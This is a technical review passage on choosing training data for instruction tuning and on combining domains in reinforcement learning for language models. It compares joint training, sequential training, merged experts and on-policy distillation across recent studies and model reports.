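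They sorted a pool of instruction examples into ten bands by distance from the target examples, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each band. If a measure of distance is useful, the nearest band should give the best model and the farthest the worst. When distance was measured using gradients, loss on the target examples rose steadily with distance on all five targets. With the other two representations, the relationship was weak or inconsistent, and sometimes the farthest band gave the lowest loss.

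However, lower loss did not guarantee better answers. In the nearest band, the sentence-meaning model led to higher test performance than gradients on four of the five targets, despite a much higher loss. This is the second weakness Xia and colleagues described.

Nayak and colleagues then used each method to select between 500 and 10,000 examples. Selection based on gradients did best on three targets: BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Selection based on the model's internal activity did best on school mathematics, and random selection was competitive on programming. As the number of selected examples grew, random selection caught up with many of the methods. In some cases, even fine-tuning on the best selection left the model no better than before.

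The rule for picking examples mattered too. Going through the target examples in turn and picking the closest remaining match for each worked well at small budgets. The original LESS rule, which picks the examples with the highest scores overall, consistently did worse than the alternatives. It may fill the budget with examples close to only a few of the target examples.

None of these rankings held on a different pool, Dolci Instruct. There, the two representations that need less compute matched or beat gradients on the tests, and no picking rule was consistently best. A developer therefore can't assume that a selector that worked on one pool will work on another.

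The paper also offers a theoretical reason why the advantage over random selection shrinks as the budget grows. It proves an upper limit on that advantage, and the limit's main budget-dependent term is proportional to *B*^(−1/*d*), where *B* is the number of selected examples and *d* is the number of dimensions in which the method represents them. But LESS uses 8,192 dimensions, so raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 lowers this term by only 0.04%. The limit could explain the observed decline only if the examples vary in far fewer dimensions, as Nayak and colleagues suggest they might. A simpler explanation is that larger samples from the same pool overlap more, and are identical when each includes the whole pool.

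### Choosing a mixture with no target

Some methods use no target examples and look for a better mixture for general use. *ADAPT* adjusts the shares of the source tasks during training. At each step, it tries an update on the current mixture and checks the loss on held-out examples from those tasks. It then changes the shares to reduce the highest of these losses. An extra term in the calculation rewards even shares, to keep one task from dominating the mixture.

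The researchers tested this on 20 types of task from the Super-NaturalInstructions collection, using three models of up to about a billion parameters and three budgets. The learned mixture had the best average on 11 outside benchmarks in four of the nine combinations of model and budget. A fixed scheme, with equal or size-based shares, was best in the other five. Most gaps were 0.3 points or less.

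The learned shares may have been too even to matter. A common measure of how many tasks a mixture effectively contains is 1/Σ*p*ᵢ², where *p*ᵢ is the share of task *i*. It gives 20 for 20 equal shares and 2 for an even split between two tasks. For one model at the smallest budget, it gave 19.7 for the learned mixture.

*ADAPT* also reports that training with learned shares matched the lowest validation loss of any fixed scheme after 4% to 38% of the tokens. The learned mixture was nearly uniform, so it can hardly explain such a large reduction in tokens. The differences in batch size and learning rate between the runs seem more likely causes.

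Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities*, work out the shares before training. They fine-tune one model on each of 309 tasks and test how well each model predicts the answers to the other tasks. The affinity *S*ᵢⱼ between two tasks is high if their models are almost interchangeable. The method, TaskPGM, then looks for the shares that maximize

*β* Σᵢ *S*ᵢ*p*ᵢ − (*λ*/2) Σᵢⱼ *S*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ

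where *S*ᵢ is task *i*'s total affinity with all the others. The first term rewards tasks that represent the collection well. The second penalizes giving large shares to two tasks that do the same job. The settings *β* and *λ* control the balance.

In a later version, *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, the mixture contains 206 of the 309 tasks, so it is not narrow. The researchers chose a setting in advance that would keep about two-thirds of the tasks, so the formula did not determine that number by itself. They also had to adjust the affinities to get a stable solution. A smaller adjustment would have left 67 tasks, and with no adjustment the whole budget went to a single task.

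The next table shows averages over six benchmarks after training on 25,000 examples. The researchers calculated the mixture once, with Qwen2-7B, and used it for all three models. LESS had the advantage of a separate model for each benchmark, trained on examples selected for that benchmark.

| Model | Uniform mixture | LESS | Learned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 37.0 | 35.5 | 39.2 |
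| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.7 | 45.0 | 48.2 |

The learned mixture came first each time, but its gains are less general than they appear from the averages. On Qwen2-7B, about three-quarters of its lead over the uniform mixture comes from one instruction-following benchmark.

After training on the uniform mixture, Qwen3.5-9B scored 23.7 on MMLU-Pro, while the older and smaller Qwen2-7B scored 41.6. Fine-tuning had probably damaged the newer model or changed how it gave its answers. The comparison doesn't include the untuned models, so some of the 11-point lead on Qwen3.5-9B may come from avoiding this damage.

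The results also depend on how the method measures affinity. In the 2025 version, Chanda and colleagues tried a second measure of how much two models' predictions differ. With 25,000 examples, Llama-2-7B scored 41.0 on BBH using the original measure and 34.5 using the second, slightly below the uniform mixture's 35.0.

### What each method requires

A method that needs many solved target examples, or hundreds of trial runs, may use more resources than it saves. The table compares what each method requires before the final training.

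| Method | Needed from the target | Other preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of experts | 32 inputs without answers | An expert for every source task |
| TaskWeb | 1,000 solved examples | A trial run for every source, repeated to reduce noise |
| TaskShop | Up to 32 examples | A map of transfer between the source tasks |
| LESS | 9 to 285 solved examples in the original tests | Gradients for every example in the pool |
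| ADAPT | Nothing | Validation examples for the source tasks |
| TaskPGM | Nothing | A fine-tuned model for every source task |

The compute needed also depends on the size of the pool. Chanda and colleagues put the preparation for LESS on their much larger collection at about 320 hours on four H100 chips, compared with 16 GPU-hours to calculate their own affinities. The 16 GPU-hours do not appear to include fine-tuning the 309 single-task models.

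Preparatory work can be reused across targets, but the final training often has to be repeated for each one. Kim and colleagues trained a new model on each target's chosen sources, and LESS also requires a new model for each target. A developer with 11 targets would have to train and store 11 models, or at least 11 add-ons, whereas a broad mixture requires only one model.

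## Reinforcement learning on several domains

Reinforcement learning needs only prompts and a way to score what the model writes, while supervised fine-tuning needs written answers for the model to copy. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve models in domains such as mathematics, programming, question answering and conversation. They can train one model on all the domains together, or a separate expert on each. Most developers want a single model, so those who train experts need a way to combine the experts.

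### How training on scored attempts differs

The main studies of this choice use a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares the model's attempts at the same prompt. Attempt *i*, with reward *R*ᵢ, receives an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A domain's influence on training therefore depends on both how many prompts it has and how hard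 they are for the model.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts different kinds of reward on a similar scale, which is useful because a mathematics answer usually gets 0 or 1, while a chat reply gets a score from another model. This division doesn't correct for answer length. If training averages over all the tokens in a batch, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes for one training stage, a mathematics solution of 10,000 tokens counts 20 times as much as a chat reply of 500. With answers of these lengths and equal numbers of mathematics and chat prompts, about 95% of the tokens would come from mathematics.

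The model also trains on its own attempts, which researchers call on-policy training. It was already fairly likely to write these texts, so the updates may disturb its other abilities less than copying someone else's answers would. But training in one domain can change the attempts the model makes in the next, which can't happen with a fixed set of written answers.

### Does mathematics training carry over?

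In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, they used solutions written by a larger model and kept only those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded correct final answers.

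| Test | Untuned | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
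| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised scores on all eight other tests, while supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on six of them. Some of these losses are probably due to answer format. HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score about 50, and a model that scores 2.3 is probably not answering in the expected form. When Huan and colleagues requested a resignation email, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning inserted "Hmm" and "Wait", as if it were working through a mathematics problem.

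A small gain in mathematics can inflate their summary measure, the Transferability Index, because it divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain on mathematics. A second supervised model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, scored +741.5 on the other reasoning tests, compared with +79.6 for reinforcement learning. Its score was so high because it had hardly improved at mathematics and its planning score had risen from 10.7 to 69.3.

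The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the better transfer to on-policy training, whether the training signal is a reward or a supervised target. But supervised training on long solutions sometimes transfers too. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), performance in other domains can fall at first and then recover as training continues, so a short run may look worse than a long one. Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Barriers*, found that gains from reinforcement learning transferred inconsistently and could vanish in domains that require a different pattern of reasoning.

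### Joint training against separate experts

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared joint training with training separate experts. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million supervised examples. They then used GRPO to train five experts, one per domain, for 400 steps each, and one joint model on all five domains for 1,000 steps. The table shows each expert's results only on tests for its own domain.

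| Test | Before GRPO | Domain's expert | Experts combined | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, AIME 2024 | 56.0 | 77.7 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| Mathematics, AIME 2025 | 51.3 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| Programming, LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 63.2 |
| Programming, LiveCodeBench v6 | 52.0 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Science, HLE | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Science, GPQA-Diamond | 42.7 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
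| Instructions, IFEval | 79.5 | 90.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Instructions, IFBench | 38.4 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| Using tools, BFCL v3 | 50.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
| Average | 48.0 | 60.2 | 61.6 | 61.2 |

The joint model beat the domain's own expert on six of the nine tests. It beat the mathematics expert after training on fewer mathematics prompts, roughly 32,000 (counting repeats) compared with the expert's 51,200, so training on the other domains seems to have helped. But the joint model trained for two and a half times as many updates as any one expert, and some of its lead may come from this longer training.

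The researchers also compared the joint model with the mathematics expert on the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, using 64 attempts per problem. They write that joint training did better on 16 problems and worse on 11, with three ties, but the scores they list for individual problems give 12 better, nine worse and nine tied. The joint model's success rate was 41 to 50 percentage points higher on three problems, and without those three the joint model would have been slightly behind. Its lead across all 30 was about three points, with a standard error of about the same size. Gains and losses largely offset each other, and the comparison can't establish that joint training is better at mathematics.

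There are two main ways to combine experts. Weight merging needs no further training. It adds the experts' changes to the weights *θ*₀ of the model they all started from:

*θ* = *θ*₀ + *λ* Σᵢ (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*₀)

Plain averaging of five experts sets *λ* to 1/5, which shrinks each expert's changes to a fifth. That may be why its mean score on the nine tests was only 53.7. A method called TIES, which drops small changes and resolves conflicts in their direction, reached 61.0.

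The "experts combined" column comes from the other method, on-policy distillation. The merged model, or student, writes an answer, and the expert for that domain supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Training then reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities, usually measured as

Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the student's probability for a token, *q* is the expert's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the student is undecided between two tokens (0.5 each) and the expert strongly prefers one (0.9 against 0.1), the gap is 0.51. It falls to 0.04 when the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2. Every domain now provides the same kind of feedback, so there are no rewards to balance.

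Training and distilling the experts took about 17,200 GPU-hours, compared with 10,050 for joint training. When the researchers cut the experts to 200 steps each, so that their total matched the joint model's 1,000 steps, the merged model averaged only 57.0.

Merging two experts' weights can also improve results in one domain while lowering them in the other. Adding the programming expert to the mathematics expert raised the AIME 2024 score from 77.7 to 80.3, but merging the same two experts produced a score of 60.4 on LiveCodeBench v5, below the programming expert's 65.0.

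*To Mix or To Merge* found a drawback of joint training that the nine tests miss. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning, without the final answer, and asked whether the reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The joint model averaged 58.1, compared with 83.3 before GRPO and 81.0 for the distilled model. It scored lowest on instruction following, at 27.5. However, the scoring program counted any reply without a readable verdict as "insufficient". The joint model follows most instructions correctly, so a reply without a verdict would nearly always be marked wrong. The paper doesn't separate these failures from real errors of judgement.

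### Training one domain after another

Joint training and training on one domain after another both look worse in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and then chat, and another in the reverse order. Training on the second domain usually made the model worse at the first, especially when mathematics followed chat.

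The first domain also limited what the model could learn from the second. A model trained on mathematics and then chat ended up 9.6 points worse at chat than one trained only on chat. In the reverse order, it was only 1.3 points worse at mathematics than one trained only on mathematics. Cai and colleagues link this to entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Mathematics training usually lowered entropy and chat training raised it. A model with low entropy writes similar attempts, which leaves fewer alternatives to reward.

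They recommend training on domains that keep entropy high, such as chat, before mathematics. That order gave a higher overall average on Qwen (42.0 against 39.7) but a clearly lower one on Llama-3.1-8B (21.5 against 27.9), because the later mathematics training erased most of what the Llama model had learned about chat. The advice may therefore not apply to other models.

Mixing the two domains in every batch didn't solve the problem either. Even when the mix was 90% mathematics, the model did worse at mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone. Its gradients for the two domains often conflicted, so Cai and colleagues adapted Yu and colleagues' gradient surgery by applying it separately to each module, such as the attention part of one layer.

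Applying gradient surgery to each module separately matters because the dot product of two whole gradients is the sum of the modules' dot products. If the dot products are −3 in one module and +4 in another, the total is +1, so ordinary surgery leaves the conflict in the first module unresolved. If they are −5 and +4, the total is −1, so ordinary surgery changes the gradients in both modules, although the second had no conflict. The next table shows the averages over 11 tests.

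| Model and training domains | Ordinary mixing | Surgery on whole gradients | Surgery by module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics and chat | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and chat | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics, chat and instructions | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |

With two domains, gradient surgery on each module separately scored 4.3 and 4.5 points higher than ordinary mixing, but surgery on whole gradients achieved most of that gain. Surgery by module shows a clear advantage only in the run with three domains. On Qwen, two-thirds of the gain came from one chat test, AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. On Llama, the mathematics average fell slightly, from 34.1 to 33.5. The method seems to have mainly helped chat, rather than improving both domains.

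### Where the damage occurs and how to repair it

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a model on four domains in sequence, using 5,120 prompts per domain. They started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which had already been trained to reason at length. The first five rows show successive stages of the same model.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Question answering | Creative writing | Average |
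|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.2 | 29.6 | 60.6 | 82.4 | 54.0 |
| After programming | 59.6 | 52.7 | 60.9 | 82.4 | 63.9 |
| After mathematics | 66.5 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 81.4 | 64.8 |
| After question answering | 59.9 | 51.0 | 62.3 | 81.8 | 63.8 |
| After creative writing | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62.3 | 86.5 | 64.2 |
| With a short return to mathematics | 66.0 | 51.1 | 62.5 | 86.0 | 66.4 |
| Joint training | 64.8 | 48.6 | 62.1 | 87.0 | 65.6 |
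| Separate experts | 66.8 | 52.7 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 67.3 |

Training on programming raised the mathematics score by 16 points before the model had trained on any mathematics. Training on question answering then lowered the score by 6.6 points. Yet during joint training, the whole gradients for question answering and mathematics were almost perpendicular, which implies that the two domains should hardly have affected each other.

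Ding and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in a single domain left between 77% and 89% of the weights practically unchanged, and that the neurons that changed most differed between domains. The most active neurons overlapped much more. Of the neurons in the most active tenth for either mathematics or question answering, 51.5% were in the most active tenth for both. Training on question answering could therefore damage performance in mathematics by changing a few neurons that the model also used for mathematics.

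A small change can do a lot of harm if the loss is sensitive to it. If later training moves the weights by *δ*, the mathematics loss changes by

*g* · *δ* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*

where *g* is the mathematics gradient before the move and *H* describes the curvature of the loss, averaged along the way. After successful mathematics training *g* should be small, so the second term can dominate. Take a loss of ½(100*x*² + *y*²), which is lowest when both weights are zero. Moving *x* by 0.1 raises it by 0.5, while the same change in *y* raises it by only 0.005.

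The researchers tested this idea by undoing part of the question-answering stage. They chose neurons that both domains used and had pushed in opposite directions, and that the stage had changed a lot. Restoring 1.3% of the units to their earlier values recovered 20.4% of the lost mathematics accuracy, while restoring the same number of random units recovered none. Restoring a wider selection of 9.8%, which included attention units, recovered 57.4% and lowered question answering by only 0.13 points.

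This is good evidence that a small part of the update caused much of the damage, but the evidence for the details is weaker. Choosing neurons only by how much both domains used them worked just as well, as long as the number taken from each layer stayed the same. The curvature in the chosen direction was 4.5 to 7.4 times that of random directions before the question-answering stage but negative afterwards, which doesn't fit the simple explanation.

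The most practical fix was to train on mathematics again for 135 steps, which recovered nearly all of the lost performance and gave the best average of any single model. A different order might have avoided most of the loss. A model trained on question answering first and mathematics second scored 63.0 and 65.3, close to both experts. For a model from Microsoft's Phi family, training on question answering after mathematics lowered the score by only 0.6 points. All these results come from single runs.

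### Why the studies disagree

The next table shows how far the results of joint training were from those of separate experts in each study. The figures for Cai and colleagues are approximate because they combine averages with gaps that the paper reports separately.

| Study | Starting point | Domains | Joint training minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Qwen3-4B-Base after supervised training | Mathematics, programming, science, instructions, tools | +1.0 on average |
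| Ding and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Mathematics, programming, question answering, writing | −1.6 on average |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, chat | −3 in mathematics, −10 in chat |

Model size is unlikely to explain the pattern. Lin and colleagues, who studied interference between consecutive updates, also used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. It did clearly worse in mathematics, chat and instruction following after joint training than after single-domain training.

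The choice of domains probably matters. In *To Mix or To Merge*, programs could check the answers in every domain, and three of the five domains required similar reasoning. The largest gap appeared when mathematics was trained together with open-ended chat. But joint training doesn't always hurt open-ended writing. Ding and colleagues' joint model beat the expert only in creative writing.

The experts also differ in strength. Ding and colleagues trained each expert until it stopped improving, while their joint model trained on only about half as many mathematics prompts as the mathematics expert. Some of the joint model's deficit may therefore come from seeing fewer prompts in each domain. The experts in *To Mix or To Merge* stopped at 400 steps. The merged model scored much lower with 200 steps, which suggests that the experts may still have been improving, and longer training might have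 put them ahead. That study also gave its model extensive supervised training in most of the domains beforehand, and its researchers acknowledge that this may have made it easier for the domains to help one another.

### What developers do

Recent model reports, sometimes from the same company, describe all three approaches. NVIDIA trained its earlier models on different tasks in separate stages, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the company's first model trained on all reinforcement-learning environments at once (an environment is a set of prompts with a way to score the answers). *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that training on 21 environments together produced stable gains, whereas training on a single environment caused severe losses on other tests.

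*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) trained in stages but combined science questions, tool use and structured output in one stage. The developers saw no loss on any test from mixing them. The domains also had similar answer lengths and checking times, so fast tasks didn't have to wait for slow ones. This second reason for combining them concerns efficiency rather than interference, and domains can differ widely in the compute they need. In *To Mix or To Merge*, 400 steps took 6,404 GPU-hours for programming and 1,141 for science.

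Joint training became harder to balance as NVIDIA added environments. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains that each domain supplied only a few examples per batch, which diluted what the model could learn from that domain. The developers kept the joint stage, but afterward they trained more than ten expert models and distilled them into one. They then trained new experts from that model and repeated the process. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes using a batch size of 8,192 in joint training to accommodate many different environments.

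The Chinese developer DeepSeek had previously trained on a mixture of domains, but for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) it replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation from experts. *Motif 3* (2026) combined seven experts this way, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve.

Developers give several reasons for using experts. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that joint training made it difficult to get good results in all domains, even with careful balancing. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) cites competing updates in joint training and the effect of order in sequential training. Beam's developers used one expert for reasoning and tool use and another for helpfulness and safety, and saw a further advantage in being able to train and test each separately.

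Most of these teams distil the experts into the student using the student's own answers, instead of fine-tuning the student on text the experts wrote. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* explains that a student trained only on expert text gets no guidance on how to continue after its own mistakes. In *To Mix or To Merge*, distillation on the student's answers averaged 61.6, modestly higher than the 60.5 for fine-tuning on the experts' answers.

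How much of the experts' improvement a single model keeps depends on the method. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a model distilled from six experts in text and images kept 97.0% of their average gain, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. In a second test with five domains, the figures were 97.5% and 94.1%. The new method starts from a merged model and concentrates on prompts that the experts can solve and the student can't. By the same measure, joint training kept about 88% of the experts' gain in Ding and colleagues' study and about 108% in *To Mix or To Merge*, though the models and tests differed.

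Distillation can also favour some domains over others. *Open-MOPD* (2026) traces this to differences in answer length and in how far the student starts from each expert. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that distillation also requires extra computation for every expert, and proposes a way to merge the experts that needs less.

The choice between these approaches may matter less than the training data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) kept a standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, and focused almost entirely on the tasks and environments. It attributes essentially all of the improvement to making these more numerous, more varied and easier to check.
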